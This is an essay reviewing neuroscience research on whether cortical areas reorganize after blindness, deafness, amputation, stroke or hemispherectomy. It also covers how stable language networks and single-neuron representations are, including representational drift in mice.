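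This is convincing for bodies and objects, but less so for grammar and equations, which have no obvious counterpart in what visual cortex normally does. Xiao and colleagues object that strengthening an existing input would explain why activity increases, but not why it depends on the task or its difficulty.

There is less evidence that the activity matters for behavior. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled the number of errors blind people made when reading Braille. Makin and Krakauer warn that such pulses affect more than the spot beneath the coil. They also find it suspicious that these pulses disrupted reading more than pulses over the touch area for the reading hand did. This difference counts against the idea that visual cortex had become a second touch area, but not against a role in language. In a later experiment, pulses over V1 impaired blind people's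 processing of word meanings.

One of Makin and Krakauer's counterexamples is children born with cataracts that surgeons later removed, in some cases as late as age 12. The children could see something immediately after surgery and were susceptible to visual illusions, so their visual circuits had evidently survived years of deprivation. But this does not rule out that the circuits had also done something else during those years, because an area could acquire a second function without losing its capacity for the first.

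#### Language or mental effort

A different objection to Bedny is that the visual cortex does something new in blind people but does not specialize in language or mathematics. A set of frontal and parietal regions called the multiple-demand network becomes active during almost any difficult task. Xiao and colleagues describe a study that compared hard and easy versions of several tasks in the same blind participants. The parts of visual cortex that responded most to difficulty in one task also tended to respond most to difficulty in the others.

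A 2026 conference poster, *The Visual Cortex in the Blind but Not the Auditory Cortex*, reports that working memory, difficult judgments by touch, estimates of duration and speeded responses all activated large parts of visual cortex in blind people but not in sighted people. The auditory cortex of people deaf from an early age showed no comparable effect. If this result holds up, losing a sense is not enough to turn an area into a general-purpose region, and something about the prior wiring of visual cortex must make it more suitable than auditory cortex.

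These results weaken the evidence for specialization but do not eliminate it. They weaken it because understanding a complex sentence is also harder than understanding a simple one. However, as Xiao and colleagues note, comparing hard and easy tasks can only detect a response to difficulty, and would miss regions that also respond differently to language and numbers. If the visual cortex did join the multiple-demand network, that would also be a large change from its visual function, which would be hard to reconcile with Makin and Krakauer's argument.

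The preprint *Semantic representations in the visual cortex of blind and sighted humans* argues that visual cortex processes words similarly in blind and sighted people. Participants read or heard 20 nouns. In both groups, words for physically similar objects produced similar patterns of activity in visual cortex, whereas words for conceptually similar objects did not. The researchers suggest that higher areas send information about an object's appearance back to visual cortex, and that this cortex is simply more excitable in blind people.

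Their explanation is plausible for single nouns but does not cover much of Bedny's evidence. An *eLife* reviewer pointed out that the experiment included neither grammar nor equations. The effect appeared only for written words, including Braille, and in V1 only in blind participants. The journal's editors judged the study's evidence incomplete.

#### What newborns start with

Whether an input is new depends on the comparison group, and nearly all these studies compare blind adults with sighted adults. Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2026) added 475 infants about two weeks old to this comparison in *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*. They measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in two regions rises and falls together while a person rests.

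In 50 sighted adults, higher visual areas were more closely coupled to hearing, touch and movement areas than to prefrontal cortex. In 30 blind adults, they were more closely coupled to prefrontal cortex. The infants resembled the blind adults. Their connectivity pattern correlated at 0.72 with that of blind adults and at 0.52 with that of sighted adults. In V1, the infants fell between the two adult groups. The strong coupling with prefrontal cortex in blind adults may therefore be more an early arrangement that years of vision would have changed than a consequence of blindness.

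This finding partly supports both views. It fits Makin and Krakauer's because an input present at birth is hardly new, and Bedny's because an area would need a broad early link to prefrontal cortex to take on higher functions. The study also found changes that seem to come from blindness. In blind adults, visual areas that respond to language are coupled most strongly to prefrontal areas that respond to language, and the same holds for mathematics. Infants lacked this pattern, although Tian and colleagues caution that regions mapped in adults may not line up with the infant brain. Functional connectivity also cannot show that two regions are directly connected, since a third region could drive both.

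The most reasonable interpretation is that pre-existing connections give visual cortex access to prefrontal signals, and life without sight strengthens and organizes that access. This also fits the finding that visual cortex responds more strongly to language and mathematics in people born blind than in those who lost their sight as adults, though Xiao and colleagues list other changes, such as responses to voices, that occur after later blindness too.

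A better experiment would combine several of these approaches. Blind and sighted people could do a grammar task and an equally difficult task without language while researchers briefly disrupted a small part of visual cortex. Bedny's account predicts that only blind people would do worse, and specifically on grammar. If the region only contributes to effort, blind people should do worse on both tasks. If blindness strengthens a capacity everyone has, sighted people should also do worse on grammar, but to a lesser degree. Current magnetic stimulation probably spreads too widely for the result to be conclusive.

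Blind people also differ from one another more than sighted people do in how V1 connects to the rest of the brain, because they lack the visual input that makes these connections more alike in sighted people. Xiao and colleagues report that V1's coupling with left frontal cortex is related to years of education. Despite this variation between people, *Stable individual plasticity patterns in blindness* found that in eight people born blind, each person's pattern of connections was distinctive enough to identify them and stayed highly stable over two years.

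### Early areas stay put while later ones adapt

Research on deaf cats gives better causal evidence because researchers can switch off a small brain area by cooling it. Makin and Krakauer describe a test of a higher auditory area that hearing cats use to locate sounds. When researchers cooled this area on one side of the brain, hearing cats no longer turned toward sounds on the opposite side but still responded normally to lights. In cats deafened soon after birth, the same cooling almost eliminated the response to lights on the opposite side.

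The area was still used to locate things, but now by sight. It also contains some visually responsive neurons in hearing cats, so visual input was not entirely new to it. Cooling A1 did not affect the deaf cats' response to lights, whereas switching off a visual area abolished the response in both deaf and hearing cats. So deafness did not change A1 in the way that surgery did in the ferrets. The obvious difference is that the surgery gave A1 direct visual input through the thalamus.

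Human vision shows a similar contrast between early and later areas. People with achromatopsia are born with working rods, the light receptors for dim conditions, but no working cones. The very center of the retina normally has only cones, so in these people the patch of V1 that represents it receives no signals. *Hierarchical cortical plasticity in congenital sight impairment* found no signs that neighboring parts of the map had spread into this patch.

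V3, a later visual area, did change. Each point in V3 sampled a smaller part of V1 than usual, which the researchers think partly makes up for the low resolution of rod vision. Reviewers worried that unsteady gaze, which is common in achromatopsia, had distorted some measurements. The researchers replied that it could not easily explain the two main findings, and *eLife*'s editors called the evidence convincing. Here the map in V1 was fixed by prior wiring, but lifelong input shaped how the next stages of visual processing used it.

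### Faces and written words

Some cortical areas need experience to specialize, yet appear in nearly the same place in every individual. Monkeys, like people, have face patches, small regions that respond more to faces than to other objects. The patches are absent at birth and emerge over the first five or six months. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques that never saw a face. Their caretakers wore welders' masks but handled and played with them every day, and a curtain hid the other monkeys.

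Normally raised monkeys consistently had four or five face patches. The three deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent or no face responses anywhere, but they had a normal map of the visual field and regions for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places. Their hand regions were larger than usual, averaging 311 cubic millimeters compared with 202 in the normally raised monkeys. The strongest hand responses were where hand regions normally lie, which suggests that hand responses had not simply replaced face responses in the areas where face patches usually form. The sample was small, but the researchers scanned each of the three animals repeatedly and the difference was large.

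Arcaro and colleagues propose an explanation that needs no inborn template for faces. A map of the visual field covers the monkey's visual system from birth. Monkeys look directly at faces, so faces keep stimulating the part of the map for central vision, and several face patches form there. Scene regions form in the part for peripheral vision. In this account, input determines whether a face region develops, while prior wiring and where the animal looks determine its location. Timing may also matter. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later account of the same experiment, reports that the monkeys' face regions remained weaker than normal even after they had begun to see faces.

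Studies of people born blind appear to contradict this. In *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity*, blind participants who explored 3D-printed faces with their hands showed face-specific responses in the fusiform gyrus, where they usually occur in sighted people. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, found a similar preference for faces after training blind adults to recognize them from images converted into sound.

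The conflict is smaller than it looks, because blind people lack only visual experience of faces. They still know about faces and can touch them. But face responses in blind people are a serious problem for the idea that gaze determines the face region's location, since a person who has never seen cannot have built the region by looking at faces. The region's connections are a likely alternative. Xiao and colleagues cite a study in which functional connectivity predicted where face responses appeared in individual brains. A model fitted to sighted people worked for blind people, and vice versa.

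An animal can also lack a face region and still tell faces apart. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* notes that monkeys raised without seeing faces can do this. In the paper's own experiment, an artificial network trained on images without faces still developed a face module, so exposure to other objects can be enough to produce one in at least some systems.

Reading is an even clearer case of learned specialization, since writing is too recent for a brain area to have evolved for it. Even so, literate people have a visual word form area, which responds to written words, in much the same place on the underside of the brain. This area develops as children learn to read, and Saygin and colleagues reported in 2016 that its location largely follows connections that exist beforehand.

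The area is not strictly visual, since sighted people who learn Braille activate it when they read with their fingers. Makin and Krakauer take this as a sign of a latent capacity rather than a new one. Blind readers use the same area, but its function in them is disputed. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that it may process the sounds or meanings of speech instead of the form of written words. If so, blind and sighted readers could have a specialized area in the same place, with similarly strong links to the language network, but with a different function.

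## What changes in the brain after amputation, stroke and surgery

Unlike someone born blind, an adult who loses an arm or has a stroke already has a finished cortical map, so these injuries show whether the map can still change. Makin and Krakauer argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* that it hardly changes. They think people recover by relying more on regions that could already perform part of the lost function, often the matching region on the other side of the brain. The evidence from adults mostly supports them. Damage around the time of birth is harder for their view to explain, because some children then develop normal language in the hemisphere that usually contributes less to it.

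### Monkeys that lost feeling in a finger or an arm

Primary somatosensory cortex (S1) contains a map of the body. Neighboring fingers have neighboring patches of cortex, and the face region lies next to the hand region. In the early 1980s Merzenich and colleagues charted the hand region of adult monkeys by touching the skin and recording from neurons. After they amputated a middle finger, its patch responded to the index and ring fingers. In other monkeys they cut the median nerve, which supplies the palm side of the thumb and the next two fingers, and the deprived cortex responded to the back of the hand instead.

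In 1991, Pons and colleagues reported a much larger change in macaques that had lost the sensory nerve supply of an arm. The hand region responded to touch on the chin. This was surprising because signals from the hand and face reach S1 through separate pathways in the brainstem, and very few fibers cross the border between the two regions. Since the monkeys were adults, the result seemed to show that the brain could reassign large pieces of cortex at any age.

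Later findings about timing and route made this less convincing. Makin and Krakauer point out that most of the new responses after the median nerve cut appeared immediately, too soon for new fibers to have grown. The connections must have existed already, and the loss of the dominant input unmasked them. The neurons kept changing over the following months. At first each responded to a large patch of skin that overlapped haphazardly with other neurons' patches, but the patches gradually became more sharply defined and orderly.

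The face responses in the hand region depended on the brainstem. In 2014, Kambi and colleagues abolished them by inactivating the cuneate nucleus, the brainstem relay for signals from the hand, but not by inactivating the face region of S1. Signals from the face had evidently crossed into the hand's pathway before they reached the cortex. The responses were also much weaker than those in the face region.

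Makin and Krakauer add that imaging can detect a faint map of the face in the hand region of people with two healthy hands, so they do not count the face signals as a new input. This argument is weaker than the one about the brainstem because it uses human scans to explain recordings from monkeys. Cortex that had served the hand still responded to the chin, but finding the change in the brainstem removes the main reason for thinking that the cortex rewired itself. Herta Flor's 1995 study linked phantom limb pain to cortical reorganization. She and Makin later conceded in their review *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* (2020) that the term "reorganization" "might be misleading" because unmasking explains so much.

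### How a winner-takes-all map exaggerates change

The mapping method that exaggerated the change in the kittens' visual cortex may also account for some of the apparent takeover here. In a winner-takes-all map of the body, each spot in the cortex gets a single label:

label(x) = the body part b for which r_b(x) is largest

Here r_b(x) is the response at spot x when researchers stimulate body part b. Suppose a spot responds to the index finger with strength 10, the thumb with strength 4 and the middle finger with strength 3, so it counts as index-finger cortex. After the index finger is amputated, researchers can't stimulate it, so the same spot counts as thumb cortex, although its response to the thumb is still 4.

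Wesselink and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2022, according to Makin and Krakauer. They mapped people's fingers in the brain, numbed the index finger with a nerve block, and drew a new map from the other four. The thumb and middle finger seemed to have expanded into the index finger's territory. The researchers then reanalyzed the scans from before the block, leaving out the index finger. This map was statistically identical to the one made after the block.

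A nerve block is too brief to show what months without a finger would do. Makin and Krakauer suspect that the all-or-nothing changes at the borders are artifacts, but they do not question other remapping. The remaining fingers also show little sign of benefiting. If they gained useful cortex, they should become more sensitive, but studies of people who had lost a finger found neither lower detection thresholds nor finer spatial acuity in the neighboring fingers.

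### Three people scanned before and after losing an arm

Earlier imaging studies compared amputees with other people, so they could not show what an amputee's own map had looked like before the operation. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, recruited people who were about to lose an arm. Over seven years they found 18 candidates, tested six before surgery, and completed the study with three.

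The three participants had two scans before the operation and more scans three and six months after it. One returned at 18 months and another at five years. In each session they tapped individual fingers, pursed their lips and curled their toes on cue. After the operation they tried to move the fingers of the phantom hand, which all three could still feel. Unlike imagined movements, these attempts made muscles in the remaining part of the arm contract. They also activated sensorimotor cortex more strongly than imagined movements did.

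To find out whether any part of the map had moved, the researchers divided S1 into a strip of 49 segments and computed a center of gravity for each body part:

center = Σ iβᵢ / Σ βᵢ

where βᵢ is the average activity in segment i. If the lips were taking over the hand region, their center should have moved toward it. But over six months, the centers for the hand, the fingers and the lips shifted no more than they did in 16 people with both arms who followed the same schedule. Lip activity inside the hand region also stayed within the normal range.

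The finer patterns lasted too. The researchers correlated each finger's activity before the operation, point by point, with its activity six months after. They also trained a classifier to tell pairs of fingers apart in one set of scans and tested it on the other, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Participant | Operation | Finger correlations at 6 months | Last scan | Classifier accuracy at last scan |
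|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Nerves rerouted to muscle or grafts | 0.68 to 0.90 | 18 months | 90% |
| P2 | Standard | 0.80 to 0.85 | 5 years | 67% |
| P3 | Standard | 0.88 to 0.91 | 6 months | 89% |

Earlier operations had left P2 with limited finger control, and the classifier already did worse than normal on the scans from before the amputation. P2's low score therefore does not necessarily mean that the map faded over five years.

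The data do contain small signs of change. In P2 and P3, finger patterns were less distinct at the last scan than before surgery, which Schone and colleagues think could come from the long gap between scans. At six months, two participants also showed less finger information for the missing hand relative to the intact one. The researchers did not correct these differences for the number of tests. They also included 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier, and whose hand and lip maps had much the same layout as those of the three main participants.

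With only three cases, the study can rule out a large takeover much more confidently than a small one. Comparing one person with 16 others detects only big departures from normal, and only one participant supplied data beyond 18 months. The scans also measured brain activity during movement, whereas the monkey experiments measured responses to touch. Schone and colleagues propose that signals from elsewhere in the brain, such as motor commands, can keep the hand map active without input from the hand. That would explain why the map survives, but not how the same neurons would respond to a touch on the face.

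Other researchers disagreed about how much the study settled. In Scientific American's *The Brain's Map of the Body Is Surprisingly Stable*, the neuroengineer Giacomo Valle said that the study ended the debate about amputation, while fellow neuroengineer Solaiman Shokur said that it contradicted the accepted view "to some extent". In Science Media Centre Spain's *The "body map" integrated into the brain does not change* (2025), Juan de los Reyes, a neurophysiologist at a Spanish hospital for spinal injuries, objected that amputation spares the nerve cells that carry sensation from the limb, so the cortex keeps receiving signals from them. He considers reorganization more likely after a spinal cord injury, which can cut those signals off completely.

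De los Reyes supports this partly by noting that surgeons attached the severed nerves to other muscles. That is true only of P1, but his point about surviving nerve cells applies to all three. Makin and Krakauer also describe a person with a spinal injury, paralyzed in all four limbs, in whom electrical stimulation of the hand region produced sensations only in the hand. One case can't rule out subtler changes, but this patient's hand region had not become a face region.

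The same seems to be true of vision. *Visual maps and adult cortical plasticity* (Wandell, 2026), a draft of a talk, concludes from many human imaging studies that adult visual cortex does not reorganize on a large scale when input from the retina changes. It links this stability to perineuronal nets, meshes of molecules that surround some neurons.

### When a stroke destroys part of the map

Amputation leaves the cortex intact, but a stroke kills part of it. The standard explanation of recovery is that surviving neurons nearby take over the functions of the dead ones. Zeiger, Marosi and colleagues tested this in mice in *Barrel cortex plasticity after photothrombotic stroke involves potentiating responses of pre-existing circuits* (2021). They used a laser and a light-sensitive dye to block blood vessels over the barrel for a single whisker, C1.

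Some neurons in a barrel respond to whiskers other than the barrel's own. In the nearby barrel for whisker D3, 32.6% of the neurons recorded before the stroke responded to D3 and 13.9% responded to C1. The share responding to C1 fell below 2% five days after the stroke and was still below its starting level a month later, though it should have risen if neurons there were taking over C1's function. A separate method, which permanently labels neurons that are active while a mouse explores with only its C1 whisker, also showed no increase two months after the stroke.

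The researchers then tried a version of forced use, a therapy that makes stroke patients rely on the affected limb. For a month they plucked every whisker on the affected side of the face except C1. In the surrounding cortex, the share of neurons responding to C1 returned to its original level but did not exceed it, and it recovered equally well in mice whose whiskers were not plucked. However, the responses became more reliable in the plucked mice. Before the stroke, C1-responsive neurons reacted to 23.2% of the whisker movements. By day 13 this had risen to 30.8% in the plucked mice, while in the other mice it fell.

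This is good evidence that no new group of neurons took over, since the researchers recorded from the same mice before and after the damage. In healthy barrel cortex, by contrast, neurons do switch toward a spared whisker after plucking, so the stroke itself may restrict this kind of change. However, the researchers recorded neurons' responses under light anesthesia and did not measure how well the mice used the whisker. Zeiger and colleagues also accept that other areas may behave differently. An earlier experiment found that some neurons in limb cortex responded to a wider range of inputs one to two months after a stroke, but it compared different mice before and after. The older view is still common. For example, *Aberrant cortical activity, functional connectivity, and neural assembly architecture after photothrombotic stroke* (2024) describes recovery as a mixture of reinforcing existing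 connections and replacing lost networks.

Experiments on movement separate recovery from changes in the map more clearly. In a study discussed by Makin and Krakauer, Nudo and colleagues damaged part of the hand region of motor cortex in squirrel monkeys. With intensive training, the monkeys regained their dexterity in three to four weeks. Electrically stimulating neighboring cortex had previously moved the elbow and shoulder, but now moved the fingers and wrist. Monkeys without training also recovered, in about two months, even though their remaining finger region shrank. Recovery therefore did not require the hand region to expand. The expansion may still have helped, since the trained monkeys recovered sooner, but training could have separately caused the expansion and the faster recovery.

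Liu and Rouiller went further and disabled the regions that might have taken over. Two monkeys that had lost the entire hand region of motor cortex recovered substantially within about four months. At nine months, temporarily inactivating what was left of primary motor cortex did not impair their performance, but inactivating premotor cortex, which helps to plan movement, brought the deficit back. Premotor cortex already contains its own map of the hand in healthy monkeys, so this result fits Makin and Krakauer's account well.

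### Language after a stroke around birth

In most adults the left hemisphere processes sentences, and a large stroke there can permanently damage language. The same kind of stroke in a newborn can have a very different outcome. These strokes occur in roughly one in 4,000 births (Georgetown University Medical Center, 2022).

Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022), in *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, studied people who had survived a large left-hemisphere stroke around birth. Years later, these people processed sentences as well as their healthy siblings, using regions of the right hemisphere that mirror the usual language regions on the left. They did have some difficulties outside language. A later paper on the same patients, *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody*, reports that they also did well on tests of word structure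 and of simple and complex grammar. The spatial arrangement of their right-hemisphere regions resembled the usual arrangement on the left.

The right hemisphere normally processes the emotion in a voice, and Newport and colleagues found that in these patients sentences and vocal emotion used somewhat separate areas. The right hemisphere also contributes to language in healthy people, especially early in life. *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing Persists* (Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues, 2022) compared 39 children aged 4 to 13 with 14 young adults. It found that language depends less on the left hemisphere in children, and that a faint version of the children's right-hemisphere pattern remains in adults. Makin and Krakauer mention another study in which children with early damage to the right hemisphere also had language problems.

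A child who loses the left language regions can therefore build on a right-hemisphere system that is already active. *Right Structural and Functional Reorganization in Four-Year-Old Children* found that, among four-year-olds who had had a left-hemisphere stroke around birth, language was better in those whose connections favored the right side more strongly. Makin and Krakauer caution that such strokes often leave many lasting disabilities, and that normal language is an exception.

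The visual word form area, which is involved in reading, is normally in the left hemisphere. *Right-Lateralization of the Visual Word Form Area after Left-Hemisphere Perinatal Stroke* reports it in the right hemisphere in proficient readers whose spoken language had also developed there. According to some theories, the area is normally on the left because the left hemisphere is better at processing the visual features of script. The findings in these patients suggest that being in the same hemisphere as the language network matters more.

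#### The woman without a left temporal lobe

One case shows in more detail how language regions depend on one another. *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language* (Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman, called EG, who lacks a left temporal lobe, probably because of a stroke before or around birth. She learned of it at 25, when doctors scanned her brain while treating her for depression. EG has an advanced degree and speaks Russian as a second language. She reports that her vocabulary is in the 98th percentile, although health professionals had told her it should not exceed a fifth-grader's.

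EG read sentences and lists of invented words in the scanner. The language network consists of the regions that respond more to the sentences. EG had a complete language network in her right hemisphere, comparable to the left-hemisphere network of 145 control participants. Her left frontal lobe, which in most people would contain language areas, was intact but did not respond to language in either of two sessions three years apart. It did respond to difficult arithmetic, as part of the multiple-demand network. Because the tissue was working, injury alone is unlikely to explain the missing language response.

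Tuckute and colleagues conclude that frontal language areas need temporal language areas on the same side to develop. A single case cannot establish this as a rule, but the repeated scans make it quite credible that the response was missing. The case suggests that even healthy cortex in the right place needs the right partner area to become a language area.

A 2026 follow-up, *The cerebellum specializes for language*, reports that the right half of EG's cerebellum contains a region selective for language. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, has language regions as the cortex does, and each of its halves connects mainly to the opposite side of the cortex. Because EG's left cortex has no language regions, the right half of her cerebellum should have lacked language input. A person born without a left hemisphere had the same cerebellar region. Perhaps language signals reach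 it by a less direct route, but language regions in the left cortex are evidently not essential to it.

### Growing up with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere in children with severe epilepsy, an operation called hemispherectomy. *Hemihydranencephaly*, a case report on a condition in which one hemisphere fails to develop, cites a series of 71 children who had this surgery at an average age of 7.2 years. Their cognitive performance changed little after surgery, but it was not necessarily normal, because epilepsy and the disease causing it may already have impaired it. Some functions may also have moved to the healthier hemisphere before the operation.

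Recognizing faces and words is a more specific test, since adults rely more on the right hemisphere for faces and on the left for words. Granovetter, Behrmann and colleagues (2022) compared people who had undergone hemispherectomy in childhood with matched controls. There were 40 patients, according to IFLScience, and their median age was 16.7, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Word and Face Recognition Can Be Adequately Supported With Half a Brain*. Participants saw a face or a four-letter word for three quarters of a second, then another for 150 milliseconds, and judged whether the two were the same. The patients averaged more than 80% correct for both faces and words, slightly below the controls.

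Guessing would produce about 50% if half the pairs matched, so one hemisphere can clearly perform both functions. There is still a deficit, and the original paper's title calls a single hemisphere "suboptimal". This fits the idea that the two functions now have to share space that normally serves mainly one of them.

Smaller operations have more selective effects. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* (2024) examined people who had part of the visual recognition cortex removed from one side of the brain in childhood. As a group, they had trouble recognizing faces and objects but not words. The researchers suggest that recognizing faces and objects normally relies on both hemispheres, so damage to either one impairs it, whereas recognizing words comes to depend on only one. Patients with surgery on the left did worse than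 comparable patients on visual recognition overall, possibly because the right side had to take on words as well.

### Whether early recovery counts as reorganization

In nearly all these cases, the region that takes over is the mirror image of the lost one or already took part in the same task. For example, a right-hemisphere region that already processed some language gains no new input or computation when it takes over, so Makin and Krakauer classify the recovery as a strengthening of latent capacity.

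This explains well where function recovers, but less well how fully it recovers. The adult right hemisphere also has some capacity for language, yet Makin and Krakauer acknowledge that adults recover much less when a stroke destroys the left-hemisphere language regions. The newborn's right hemisphere must therefore acquire abilities that the adult's either never developed or can no longer develop. Calling this a change in degree is defensible, but it is a large change, from contributing a little to language to supporting complete mastery of grammar. Tuckute and colleagues instead describe the same evidence as a sign that the two hemispheres are largely interchangeable for language early in development.

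Latent capacity can explain any recovery unless researchers measure that capacity beforehand. Explaining the ferret results by similar operations has the same weakness. In one study of adults with stroke, activity patterns in the right frontal cortex during listening predicted how well their language later recovered. No comparable measurement exists for newborns, because nobody can map their language regions before they have any language.

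The body map may offer a stronger challenge. Schone and colleagues mention that other studies have found remapping in children, and they cite work showing that face responses in S1 are altered in people born without a hand but not in people who lost one later. A person born without a hand never had a finished hand map to preserve. It would therefore be useful to know whether disrupting the cortex that would normally serve the missing hand impairs these people's use of the body parts that now activate it.

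## Stability of areas and stability of single neurons

The finger maps that survived amputation were measured with brain scans, which divide the brain into small cubes called voxels and estimate the activity in each from blood oxygen. A voxel 2 millimeters wide holds more than 100,000 neurons, judging by the size of the cortex and its total number of neurons. The voxel could respond the same way for years while the neurons inside it switched roles. Whether cortical specialization is stable therefore depends on whether one means areas, smaller patches or single neurons.

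### The language network in 806 people

The language network is a good test of stability at the level of areas because researchers have scanned so many people with similar tasks. The most common task, also used with EG, the woman without a left temporal lobe, compares brain responses to sentences with responses to invented words. A task that picks out a region by its function is a functional localizer. The usual version of this one takes two runs of about six minutes. Tuckute, Lee and colleagues shortened it by showing each word for only 200 milliseconds (*A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, 2026).

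*Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* (Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues, 2022) combined scans of 806 adults. The researchers marked the 10% of voxels in each person that responded most selectively to language, then calculated the share of people in whom each location in a standard brain was marked. The highest share was 82%, whereas it would have been 100% if the network were in exactly the same place in everyone. Aligning the brains by their cortical surfaces raised the highest share to 90%, so some of the apparent variation comes from imperfect alignment.

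Each person's map is fairly repeatable. In the left hemisphere, the response patterns in odd- and even-numbered runs correlated at about 0.75 (converted from the transformed values in the paper). This figure is slightly inflated because the researchers dropped sessions with negative correlations and used the best session from anyone who had several. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* separately identified a language network in every participant from functional connectivity alone, and this network closely matched the regions that responded to a language task. The individual differences are therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the localizer.

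A spot that belongs to the language network in one person may belong to a different network in another, so averaging the two people's scans mixes the networks together. Lipkin and colleagues found that regions taken from their group atlas underestimated the response to language compared with regions located in each person. Areas from the 2016 Glasser map did even worse, especially in the frontal lobe.

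This is why researchers locate the network separately in each participant. They use some runs to find the region and a different run to measure its response, so that chance fluctuations in the runs used to find it don't inflate the result. Researchers have since used the localizer to look for language units in artificial language models.

### Patches that group averages hide

Finer divisions of the cortex can exist in every person and still disappear when scans are averaged across a group. Gordon, Rajesh and colleagues examined unusually long scans of 27 people in their April 2026 preprint, *Parallel processing chains span cytoarchitectures to organize association cortex*. They found that much of association cortex consists of small patches linked into chains by functional connectivity. The average person had about 137 chains of three or four patches each, and the average patch covered 176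 square millimeters, roughly the area of a thumbnail.

Every participant had these chains, but most were impossible to see in a map averaged over 1,015 people. When the researchers instead scored how chain-like each person's connections were before averaging the scores, the map from the 1,015 people closely resembled the one from the original 27 (a correlation of 0.83). Chains are therefore densest in the same parts of the cortex in different people, particularly the frontal lobes, even though the individual patches don't line up.

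The chains also cross the borders of the areas that anatomists define by cell make-up. Each area contained 2.5 patches on average, and the patches of one chain usually lay in different areas. This comparison is approximate because the anatomical borders came from a standard map rather than from the participants' own brains. Gordon and colleagues also showed that some chains match known functions. In seven of eight people with suitable scans, the regions that respond to faces were more closely connected to one another than expected by chance.

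### Neurons that change roles within weeks

None of these scans can follow a single neuron. Researchers can do this in mice, and they have found that many neurons gradually change what they respond to even though the task and the animal's performance stay the same. They call this representational drift.

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues studied the parietal cortex, an association area that helps convert what an animal sees into movement, in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex* (2017). Mice ran through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality, where white or black walls at the start indicated whether to turn left or right at the end. The researchers imaged the same neurons for about a month as five mice that had already mastered the task performed it.

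On any given day, about 29% of the active neurons carried information about the type of trial, but only about 2% did so on every day that the researchers could identify them. The researchers also modeled how each neuron's activity depended on the mouse's position, running and other aspects of the task. After about 20 days, a neuron that had fit such a model was more likely to have lost or changed its relationship to the task than to have kept it. About 7% of neurons stayed consistent throughout. Fewer than 5% switched their preference from one type of trial to the other.

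The mice needed this area for the task. When the researchers silenced it in another group of mice, correct choices fell from about 85% to just above chance, although the silencing may have spread to neighboring cortex.

Neurons in the main cortical area for smell drifted even more. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) cemented electrodes in place and followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. They presented the same four or eight odors every eight days. Within a day, the strength of a neuron's response to an odor predicted 94% of the variation in its other responses to that odor. This fell to 52% after eight days and 8% after 32 days. Only 2.8% of the neurons responded stably to the odors over the whole period.

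To measure the rate of drift, the researchers treated the responses of all the neurons to one odor as a vector, with one number per neuron. The angle between the vectors from two days is 0 degrees if they point the same way and 90 degrees if they are unrelated. This angle grew by 1.0 to 1.3 degrees per day, depending on the calculation method.

Pairing an odor with an electric shock did not slow the drift, although the mice kept trying to escape from that odor. Daily exposure slowed it to 0.4 degrees per day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odors, but the effect disappeared once the exposure stopped. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar odors also helps rule out a technical error. If the drift had come only from the electrodes losing track of neurons, responses to both kinds of odor should have changed equally fast.

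### How behavior can stay the same

Neurons can change roles without affecting behavior. For example, suppose a downstream cell adds twice neuron A's activity to neuron B's, and the mouse turns left if the total is above 7.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Total (2A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, white walls | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Day 1, black walls | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Day 20, white walls | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Day 20, black walls | 1 | 2 | 4 |

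On day 1 only neuron A distinguishes white from black, and on day 20 only neuron B does. The totals are the same on both days, so the mouse makes the same turns. But an ablation experiment would give different results on the two days. Silencing A on day 1 makes both totals 2, so the mouse can no longer tell the walls apart. Silencing A on day 20 leaves totals of 8 and 2, so the mouse still turns correctly.

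In general, if a readout gives neuron i the weight wᵢ, a set of changes Δrᵢ in the neurons' responses leaves the output alone whenever

Σ wᵢΔrᵢ = 0

For the white walls, A changed by −3 and B by +6, so the sum is 2(−3) + 6 = 0. With two neurons, only one direction of change leaves the readout the same. With N neurons and one readout, there are N − 1 such directions, which together span what theorists call the null space. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes how redundancy, in which many neurons carry the same information, lets neurons change without disturbing the output. The changes don't have to be coordinated, because in a large population most random changes lie mainly in the null space.

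This only partly explains the parietal results. Driscoll and colleagues trained a program, called a decoder, to infer the type of trial from one day's neural activity, then tested it unchanged on later days. Its accuracy stayed above chance but declined, so some of the drift must have affected the readout. In the smell cortex, a fixed decoder performed close to chance after 32 days.

#### Readouts that adapt

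The downstream cells might also keep adjusting their weights. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) simulated a decoder that updates itself each day from changes in which neurons are active together, without information about the stimulus. It remained accurate long after a fixed decoder's accuracy had fallen to chance. It worked best when a few neurons changed abruptly, because a large jump is easier to distinguish from noise than a small shift in every neuron.

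Real drift seems to include many such jumps. Micou and O'Leary reanalyzed the parietal recordings and attributed about 74% of the changes to sudden jumps, compared with 58% in recordings from visual cortex, though the difference could be due to chance. The simulation shows that readjustment is possible, but not that the brain does it. To test that, researchers would need to record a drifting population and the cells that receive its signals at the same time.

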